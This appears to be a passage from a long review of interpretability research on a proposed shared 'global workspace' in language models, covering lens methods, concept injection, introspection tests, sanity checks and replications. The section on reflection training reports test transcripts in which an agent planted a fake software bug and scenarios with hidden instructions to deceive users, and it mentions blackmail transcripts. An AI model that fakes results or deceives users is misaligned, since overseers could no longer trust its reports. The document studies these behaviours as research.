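The autoencoder directions are a better control because the autoencoder learns them by reconstructing activations, without using derivatives of the output. In the early workspace layers, the 1% of these directions most closely tied to the J-space had a higher MLP gain than the J-lens vectors. A direction therefore doesn't have to be selected using derivatives to have a high gain. However, the researchers used the J-lens to choose that 1%, so derivatives still played some part in the selection.

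Two further controls would help. The first is to multiply the averaged Jacobian by random output directions instead of the output vectors of real tokens. The resulting directions would also have large average effects on the final layer but would not correspond to words. If the network amplified and relayed them equally well, the objection would explain most of the evidence from the weights. The second is to search for relay heads with a version of the lens that blocks all effects on later positions. Gurnee and colleagues built such a version for their comparison of methods, and the heads that move information between positions cannot affect which vectors it selects.

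The objection is much weaker against the behavioural results. A direction chosen because it makes the model say "China" need not make the model answer "Beijing" to one question and "Asia" to another. Butlin and colleagues themselves say the effects of J-lens vectors were not predictable. For countries, then, there is strong evidence that one representation has many uses. The evidence that the weights give the J-space special treatment is suggestive, but it partly follows from how the method defines that space.

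### Reusable operations and shared channels

Earlier research found that language models form reusable representations of operations. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", the model forms an internal vector that represents the task of giving opposites. Researchers call this a *function vector* or *task vector*. If they extract it and add it while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model tends to give the opposite of whatever word it receives.

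Function vectors complement the France-to-China test because they apply one operation to different objects, rather than different operations to one object. The swap of "doubled" for "tripled" in the arithmetic example suggests that the J-space can also contain operations. Gurnee and colleagues cite findings that function vectors can be read in terms of vocabulary tokens and that a small number of attention heads transport them, at depths similar to those of the relay heads. Future work could check whether these are the same heads. However, function vectors have the same weakness as the swaps as evidence that many parts of the network use the same representation, because a vector can work in many prompts even if the same later component reads it every time.

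Some of what a model represents is in a format that its other parts cannot use. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model stores facts about a person in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another after the text has moved on. When asked explicitly about those facts, the model can use only the first format. A probe trained on the second format could find the facts even though the model cannot use that format to answer.

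Studies of how attention heads connect suggest an arrangement between private channels and one common space. Wang mapped the connections among all the heads, neurons and embedding matrices of several transformers, and found that heads communicate across many layers instead of mainly with the next one. This would be expected if content stays available in the residual stream for later use. But the heads also form communities, which suggests that several partly separate groups of heads read what the network writes.

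*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports weak evidence that attention heads use distinct subspaces even when they contribute to the same behaviour, in this case attending to the previous token. This doesn't contradict the results for Claude, since Gurnee and colleagues would expect routine work like keeping track of the previous token to happen outside the J-space. The same comparison among Claude's relay heads would show whether they all carry the same content or each carry a different part of it.

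## Whether the network can report the content on request

If many parts of a network can use a representation, the parts that produce words should be among them. Researchers can test this by changing what the network represents and then asking it what it is thinking about.

Verbal report has long been the standard test of conscious access in people. Dehaene and colleagues explain that the processors for speech are among those that receive the workspace's contents, so people can describe whatever enters it. Report is also a demanding test for a language model, because the answer to "What are you thinking about?" could be any concept, whereas a circuit that looks up capitals only has to respond to countries. A model that answers correctly for many concepts must have some general way to put its representations into words.

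Reports are imperfect evidence, though. Butlin and colleagues cite Block's argument that people may have experiences they cannot report, perhaps because they forget them too quickly. People also make up explanations for their own mental processes, and language models seem to do something similar. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A model can therefore report a result correctly and be wrong about how it reached that result.

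For the J-space, the test is also partly circular, because adding the J-lens vector for "rugby" should by construction make the model say "rugby" more often, whether or not it is reporting anything. The informative results are those that don't follow from this construction, such as a concept reaching the output only when someone asks for it.

### Naming an item

In the simplest test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer" in a late workspace layer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

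They repeated this in fourteen categories, choosing each replacement at random from items outside the model's ten most likely answers. A trial succeeded if the replacement reached the top five. This criterion is more lenient than the one for two-step questions, where the new answer had to come first.

They also ran the swap with concept directions derived without the lens. For each concept, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance.

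| What the swap exchanges | New item reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |
| Remainders, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The 88% is close to what one would expect from how the lens is constructed, because the model is about to say a word and the edit strengthens a direction that promotes a different one. The contrast between 59% and 5% is more interesting, even though the split gives the J-space component an advantage by assigning it whatever most resembles a push towards a word. The remainder still contains most of what distinguishes one concept from another, and a model with a general ability to describe its own representations could have put that into words too.

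The researchers made all the edits the same size. Variance is proportional to squared length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the direction's length. Equalising the sizes therefore makes it almost four times longer relative to the remainder. The table shows that the J-space component has more effect than the remainder at equal size, but not how much each part contributes at its original size.

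The clamp provides less evidence here than it did for two-step questions. It acts in every layer, including the last few, where a J-lens vector is almost the same as the direction that directly raises the word's score. Holding the coordinate for "rugby" there would largely prevent the model from saying "rugby", however the information reached those layers. This problem was much smaller in the two-step test because the clamped concept and the answer were different words.

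The swap also does not show that the model had chosen an item before it had to answer. An experiment with seven prompts suggests that it sometimes does choose in advance. The user asked the model to think of an item but not reveal it yet. While the model was still processing this request, the item it would later name was already at or near the top of the J-lens list. This was usually not the case in the base model, the version trained only to predict text, before the *post-training* that turns it into an assistant.

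### Noticing an injected concept

A harder test is to inject a concept into the network and check whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made the injected vectors by applying the "Tell me about" method to 50 random words. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

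Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. But some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false positives, and base models gave so many that they showed no net success.

The model must report detecting an injected concept before naming it, because an injection could make it say the word without recognising anything about its own state. For example, a model pushed towards the word "love" might begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love". To report a detection first, the model has to respond to more than an increased tendency to say the word. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make models say yes, and found that they did not on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with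 no.

The model may also claim a detection because doing so gives it an opportunity to mention the concept. A variant of the prompt removed this reason by letting the model name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported injected thoughts in 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the experiment in the prompt seems to matter more. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

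The model may also notice that something is odd without knowing what it is. Random vectors, which stand for no concept, led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials when they were strong enough. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength, and the words the model gave for them followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism for detecting activations that are unusual in their context. If so, the model must name the concept correctly to show that it has access to the content, because a correct "yes" shows only that it detected something unusual.

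Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found the effect in open-weight models. The models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, across varied prompts and dialogue formats. The ability emerged from post-training, which is consistent with base models failing in the earlier study. Researchers can also train the ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and correctly named one it had not been trained on. This shows that a network can learn to report such contents, but not that it could do so before the training.

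### Injecting J-lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test by writing the start of the model's answer, including the claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. In most trials, it correctly named the concept whose J-lens vector they had injected. This success rate isn't comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1, because the model no longer had to notice the injection.

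A different strength of the test is that the researchers injected the concept only while the model read the user's message. Without an injection, the model named "elephant", and the J-lens already showed "elephant" at one point in that message. With "lightning" injected, the model named "lightning", but only at the place in the answer where the concept belonged. The J-lens averages effects over all later positions, so its construction does not require the word to appear only where it belongs. The reports also depend heavily on the relay heads.

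When the researchers injected the two parts of the concept directions separately, the J-space component produced nearly as many correct reports as the J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength, which largely answers the concern about edit sizes in the naming test.

### Holding a concept in mind

People can bring a concept to mind on request and keep it there while doing something else. To test whether Sonnet 4.5 can do something similar, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers and sometimes "lemon", along with words such as "imagine" and "thinking". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model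 still copied the sentence in both cases.

These examples seem to show deliberate control, but how much depends on the baseline. The concept almost never appeared in the J-space when the prompt didn't mention it, but mentioning it without any instruction put it there on most trials. Asking the model to focus on it added only a little.

Instructions were better at keeping a concept out. When the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared much less often than after a bare mention, but more often than with no mention. Telling the model not to think about it had almost no effect compared with a bare mention. The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect in psychology, where trying to suppress a thought makes it more frequent. The best evidence of control is the difference between calling a concept irrelevant and merely mentioning it, because both prompts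 contain the concept.

Lindsey had found a similar pattern using whole concept vectors instead of the J-lens. Models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as a direct instruction. The effect appeared in every model tested, including those that did poorly at detecting injected concepts. Controlling a representation and reporting it therefore seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

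When a post-trained model fails to suppress a concept, words such as "fail" and "damn" also tend to appear in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" were among the top five J-lens tokens in 93% of the post-trained model's trials, and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. Neither ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Dehaene and colleagues relate this to monitoring one's own errors. But the concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful suppressions to compare with the failures. The words might be a reaction to the instruction itself, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

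Another experiment tested whether an instruction changes more than the J-space. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded. The same probe did respond to real Python code. The results were similar for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The model can therefore represent an imagined property in the J-space while keeping its representation of the actual text. The experiment does not show that instructions affect only the J-space, because a probe trained on real Python would not detect a separate representation of imagined Python.

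### The same text with a different question

A question can also change which concepts enter the J-space without naming them. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage, asking the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text that a good prediction depends on. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model correctly answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared among the top J-lens tokens. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and words for "adjective" appeared among the top tokens at three positions in the passage.

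The same pattern held for verb tense, British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone. The model's predictions matched the property whichever question came first. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", even though the J-lens rarely or never showed the name of the dialect. In the line-length experiment, numbers likewise appeared in the J-space only when the task called for them.

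Because the passages are identical, the question must cause the difference. But it might do so by simple association, with the words "part of speech" bringing up grammatical terms in general, much as mentioning a concept brings up that concept. Comparing how much "adjective", "noun" and "verb" rise in passages that call for an adjective would help test this. If all three rose equally, the question would have introduced a topic rather than made the model's own analysis of the passage available.

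### Influence without report

The model can evidently use a property without naming it in the J-space, but in these experiments it could also name the property when asked. A stronger case would be content that affects the output but that the model cannot report even on request.

Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, looked for such content in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by splitting concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder and injecting each separately. The model reported the J-space components but denied detecting the remainders. Yet a remainder could raise the log-probability of the concept's token by 21, which multiplies the probability by about 1.3 billion. The model never named these concepts, while a natural-language autoencoder given the same activations named them almost every time.

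In one variation, Viswanath joined the J-space component of one concept to the remainder of another. The model named only the first concept, while the autoencoder described both. Since the model did report a concept in these trials, a general failure to respond doesn't explain why it omitted the second.

The effect is less impressive than it sounds, because a token can become a billion times more likely and still be improbable. A log-probability of −30, for example, would rise to about −9, or about 1 in 8,000. Raising the probability of a word the model never outputs is also a rather weak influence on behaviour. A better test would be whether the unreported concept changes the model's answers to other questions.

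The line between reportable and unreportable content also depends on how many J-lens vectors the J-space component may contain. Viswanath tried several numbers and used those that gave the cleanest results. Reportability changed gradually as the number increased, so the 0% figure partly reflects this choice.

Injected vectors are artificial. Bogdan and Lindsey found a more natural example, in which facts about people have two formats and the model can use only one of them to answer questions. Unlike the split into components, this distinction comes from how the model itself stores the facts.

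Content can also be in the J-space without reaching the output. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-lens, far more than in the base model. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. The content went unreported, but nobody asked the model whether it had an objection, so it may or may not have been reportable.

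### Practising reflections

If a model uses the same representations for reasoning and reporting, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation when nobody asks for a report. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 task prompts, stopped it partway through each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words. They then trained Haiku to write these reflections without the principles in the prompt. The training rewarded only the reflection, not the work before it.

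The researchers did not ask the model to reflect during the tests. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. The model had to summarise the agent's progress. The other test used 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A language model graded each response from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest. The researchers also ablated the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training (176 words in the first test and 63 in the second).

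| Average dishonesty | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model more honest in situations where it had never practised the honest action. On fake bugs, the ablation removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. On hidden instructions, the ablation made both models worse. The trained model's advantage fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of it remained.

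The behavioural improvement alone is weak evidence that reports and silent reasoning share a format. Fine-tuning often affects behaviour beyond the examples it uses, and training on thousands of reflections on honesty might make a model more honest in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues relate the effect to earlier work in which models apply what they learn from training text to different inputs. A better test would compare training on these reflections with training on an equal amount of text about the same principles that doesn't answer a question about the current task. If both worked equally well, the improvement would not depend on practising reports.

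The ablation on fake bugs is stronger evidence, because it links the improvement to particular J-lens vectors. But the objection to the blackmail experiment applies here too. Removing the vectors for "honestly" and "truth" makes those words harder to write, and most of the improvement on this test came from the model openly admitting that the bug was fake. The original model might be unaffected because it already seldom made such admissions. Applying the ablation only while the model reads the transcript, before it starts to write, would help separate effects on its reasoning from effects on its choice of words.

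## How structure can be read into a network that lacks it

A method can show structure that the network did not create. The structure may come from the input text or from a procedure flexible enough to fit almost anything, and people who hope to find structure may see more than the results support. These problems affect probes, lenses and interventions. Researchers can detect them by running the same method on cases where they already know the answer, including some with no structure to find.

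### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis compared so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and it did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs similar checks, because probes, autoencoders and some causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

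The simplest check is to run the whole analysis on many random versions of the network. If the trained network scores T and researchers randomise the weights B times, then

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1)

estimates how easily a score of T could arise without training. With 20 random versions the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a modest number is enough for the usual 5% threshold. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random versions each.

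| What the probe predicts | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differs significantly from the random versions |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers differ significantly from the random versions |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M, with trained embeddings and random layers as the comparison | The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduce this to about 38% by the end, and the trained layers do clearly better than that |

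A probe can detect the sentiment of film reviews in a random network because the network still gives every word its own arbitrary vector. Its activations therefore preserve a lot of information about which words the review contained, and the probe can learn that some of those vectors go with praise. Above-chance accuracy shows that the sentiment can be predicted from the text, but the trained network must beat the random versions to show that training added something. A tie doesn't mean that the layer lacks the information. Hewitt and Liang's random tags rule out a different shortcut, in which the probe memorises words.

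Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model and several random versions. One random version kept the trained embeddings, another randomised those too, and a third was the model before its first training step. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

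To score a direction, a language model read passages that activate it, wrote a description, and then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the direction. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, directions from the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. But for the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

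Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no learning by the network. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few concepts from a long list, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

In a random network, the same few concepts are still present, along new directions. An autoencoder can find those directions and a reader can label them, but the structure comes from the language, not from the network's computation. The researchers leave open how much of their result this explains, because random networks may also make their inputs sparser.

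Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each direction's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, while in the random versions directions tended to respond to one token or a few. So a direction that just means "this token is *bank*" can exist without training, but one that responds to the same idea in many different words probably requires it.

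In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They froze either its directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
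|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

We can't conclude from these scores that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. But the version with limited movement, which did especially well, is less random than it sounds, because its directions could still change substantially during training. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a direction of the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any useful perpendicular direction learned in training. That direction has a similarity of 0.6 with u, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

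*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured weights and found that more neurons matched autoencoder directions closely tied to the J-space than directions with little connection to it. If artefacts are more common among the directions with little connection, part of that difference is unrelated to a workspace.

Tests of a shared space differ in how much they need a comparison with an untrained network. The swap of "spider" for "ant" hardly needs one, because a random network contains no information about how many legs an ant has. Measurements of geometry and connections need it much more, since residual connections alone make neighbouring layers similar. Wang's map of GPT-2 small passed this comparison. Word lists fall in between. In a model with trained embeddings and random layers, the input word would remain in the residual stream, so a lens might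 well show the same readable word at many layers. Words absent from the prompt are therefore better evidence of computation than words that persist across layers.

Partly trained versions of a network are also useful for comparison because they show when a pattern appears. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* is a public collection of lens data for an open model at 24 points in its training. For each point, it includes the lens's effect on 32 fixed random directions at one layer, and it also includes full matrices for the final model. Its creator knew of no earlier J-lenses computed across training.

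### Several explanations for the same results

Even when training gives a network real structure, an analysis can misdescribe it, because incompatible explanations may fit the same results. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

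One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that match its steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

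Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found with the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was not significant beyond four gates.

These counts probably overstate the practical problem. A part that still works when the rest of the network is removed may not be the part the full network relies on, and many of the explanations may differ only slightly. A language model also has to do many tasks with the same weights, which might reduce the number of possible explanations, as multi-task training did here. But nobody has shown that it does, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

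*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny system to show where the ambiguity comes from and how to reduce it. Two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output for every input, and so does one that includes only B. The two explanations are equally simple, so a researcher can't use simplicity to choose between them, but can test them by intervening on the units. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A in the same way.

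The France-to-China swap has a similar ambiguity. Suppose the circuit for capitals reads a direction a and the circuit for currencies reads a different direction b, with separate versions for each country. The network always writes the two together:

France = a_F + b_F

China = a_C + b_C

Suppose also that both parts make the model equally likely to say the country's name. The J-lens vector for "France" will then point along a_F + b_F, and swapping it for the vector for "China" will change both answers, even though the two circuits have no direction in common.

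As with the two codes for France discussed earlier, researchers could reveal the split only by changing one part and leaving the other alone. They could look for a separate direction that controls each kind of answer, then test each direction on the other question. If the network never writes one part without the other, the distinction matters little in practice, and it would be reasonable to call the sum a shared code. The distinction matters if some texts activate only one part, because a lens that measures the sum would then give a misleading reading.

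### Maps that can align almost anything

Researchers often have to search for the directions that correspond to a variable, and a flexible enough search can succeed on any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for distributed alignment search, which learns new coordinates in which to perform interchange interventions.

Take the sentences about John and Mary, and a hypothetical algorithm with one variable, which records whether the later part of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. A flexible map can make any suitable network appear to use this variable:

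1. Every input leads to a different activation, so the map can treat the activation as a serial number for the input. It works out the variable's value for that input and puts it in a coordinate of its own.
2. The researcher replaces that coordinate with the value from another sentence. The combination is usually one that no real input produces, so the inverse map can send it anywhere.
3. Some activation in the layer leads to each possible output. The inverse map picks one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

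The map has now carried out the algorithm, and the network has only supplied distinguishable activations and reachable outputs. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, the network and the algorithm compute things in compatible orders, and the network solves the task. The experiments suggest that the last assumption is often unnecessary. On sentences like these, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia models of several sizes and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

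Restricting the map to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates removes most of this freedom, because the same rule must then work for every input. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance on the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can perform part of the task.

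Testing on new material is another safeguard. The flexible map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names, whereas a map that had captured the network's own variable should have worked on the new names too.

The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks represent variables linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes don't, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to use a nonlinear representation for a causal variable. This gives the assumption some support, but it is hard to know how much because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

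*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter standard requires a separate block of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm. Much of the dispute over a shared space is about location. A network could behave exactly as if it had one "country" variable while storing the country in several places.

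The J-lens swap, which involves no training on the task, gives researchers much less freedom than a trained map. They still have to make some choices, including the range of layers, the strength of the edit, and how many J-lens vectors may make up a J-space component, a number that Gurnee and colleagues varied between experiments. In the injection experiment, they reported each kind of vector at its most effective strength. That is fair for comparing the kinds of vector, but it makes each success rate somewhat too high. Choosing the settings on half of the concepts and reporting results on the other half would fix this.

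### Choosing what to read

A lens produces far more words than anyone can report, so a reader has to select. The interactive display that Gurnee and colleagues use shows a list for every token position at each of 25 layers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore gives 500 lists, or 5,000 entries if the reader looks at the top ten in each. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the reader would regard any of 50 as relevant to the prompt. Even if the lists were completely random, the expected number of relevant entries would be

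5,000 × 50 / 100,000 = 2.5

so a reader who searched the whole display would usually find something. For a single list, chosen in advance, the expected number is only 0.005. Real lists repeat themselves and favour some words, so researchers have to measure the rate of accidental hits instead of calculating it.

The published examples are vivid partly because they were selected, so seeing "orange" in one list from the citrus-fruit example proves little on its own. But the researchers also scored many trials of this kind with a fixed rule: a trial succeeded if the target was the lens's top word at any layer and any position. This rule is generous, but the result is convincing because almost no trials without the instruction succeeded under the same rule.

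Their work on injected concepts shows a good way to use a chance observation. They noticed "elephant" in the lens during the user's message, which suggested to them that the model uses the J-space at those positions when it answers. They then tested the idea by injecting 100 concepts there.

It is a mistake to test an idea on the examples that suggested it. If a researcher reads 40 lists, notices that "damn" keeps appearing, and then counts it in the same 40 lists, the count will be too high, because the researcher would have picked another word if "damn" had been rarer. The difference that Gurnee and colleagues report between the post-trained and base models seems too large to come from selection alone, even if they did choose the word this way. Smaller differences would need to be tested on new prompts.

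The same caution applies to theories. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda grants that the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions about the lens, but warns that analysis done after the results are in is easy to overinterpret. The conditioning test that Dehaene and colleagues suggested avoids this problem. The order of intermediate results in a sum is also hard to adjust afterwards. Three numbers can appear in six orders, so one correct sequence could easily be luck, but the odds of ten sums all following the right order by chance would be about 1 in 60 million.

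Blind scoring would show how much the word lists really tell a reader. Researchers would fix the layer and position beforehand, then show someone a list along with five prompts, one of which produced it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- Lists that the researchers have shuffled among the prompts should bring the score back to 20%. If they don't, something other than the lists is giving the answer away.
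- Lists from an untrained network, or from a lens with a randomly rotated matrix, show how much the procedure contributes by itself.
- Another person, who sees only the prompts, writes down the words they would expect. If these work as well as the lens's words, the lens may still be accurate, but it adds little to reading the text.

The last comparison is especially important when researchers use a lens to look for hidden motives, because anyone reading a transcript about blackmail would expect words like "leverage". The comparison of the three lenses didn't depend on a human reader, because the researchers specified the hidden concept for each prompt. However, using each lens's best layer slightly favours all three.

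### Networks whose structure is known

All of these controls involve cases where a structure should be missing. Researchers also need cases where it is present, to see whether a method finds it and describes it correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations of 100 dimensions. They generated 3,200 random concept directions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, so they knew which directions an autoencoder should find. They trained four autoencoder designs and counted a concept as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

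When all concepts were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts (3 in one case). The fourth, which strictly limits how many directions it can use for each activation, recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as they are in language, all four explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design then recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A method can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that don't match the underlying concepts.

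The search for J-space components has a similar weakness because it also looks for a few directions that reconstruct an activation, but it has the advantage of using J-lens vectors that are fixed in advance. Researchers could calibrate the search by adding up 25 known J-lens vectors, mixing the sum with other activity that makes up 90% of the variance, and counting how many of the 25 it recovers.

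Artificial activations test only how well a method reads them. To test claims about computation, researchers need a whole network with a known mechanism. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the location of every step is known. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so they are an easy test. InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, so their weights look more natural. Researchers have mainly used it to check methods that search for circuits.

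A few researchers have built networks with an explicit workspace. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal and colleagues had specialised modules compete to write to a small shared memory, which all the modules then read. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained a controller to pass information between modules through a workspace. The controller learned to add two numbers by sending one of them repeatedly through a module that adds 1. In both designs, the researchers know where the shared contents are and which modules can receive them.

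So far, researchers have calibrated mostly general tools. They have tested autoencoders on artificial activations and circuit searches on Tracr and InterpBench, and Makelov and colleagues used a three-unit network to show a weakness of subspace patching. The tests that bear most directly on a shared space don't seem to have been checked in a comparable way. These include the J-lens swap across many questions, the ablation of the most active J-lens vectors, the MLP gain and the search for relay heads.

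The most useful calibration would compare two networks that behave identically. A compiler like Tracr could produce one in which a single "country" variable feeds the steps for capitals, currencies and naming the country, and another that computes the country separately for each step. The naming step is necessary because the J-lens can find a concept only through its effect on the output. If the swap changed all the answers in the first network but only the country's name in the second, it would be a good test of sharing. In a variant of the second network, the naming step could read every copy of the country. The swap would probably change all the answers in this variant too. If it did, the swap could not distinguish one shared code from several private codes that the network always writes together.

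## What repeating the tests on other models found

Most of the results on the J-space come from one company's models and one team's code. Repeating the tests elsewhere helps show whether the results hold for language models in general or depend on how Anthropic trains Claude or how the team implemented its methods. Outsiders can't run these tests on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Every outside replication therefore uses a different model, and usually different code, so a failure is hard to interpret.

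Anthropic invited the first commentaries and gave Nanda an advance draft of the study. Nanda works for a competitor, however, and reported several failures.

### A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported the results in Nanda's commentary. They averaged the lens over 25 prompts of 128 tokens instead of 1,000 prompts, and skipped the first four tokens of each because activations there are unusually large. They also had to write new test questions to suit the model's abilities.

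| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Opposites in other languages | Replicated, for both reading the concept and swapping it |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Passages that evoke an unnamed idea | Low scores, but the team counts this as a success because only one word was accepted and related words ranked high |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
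| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
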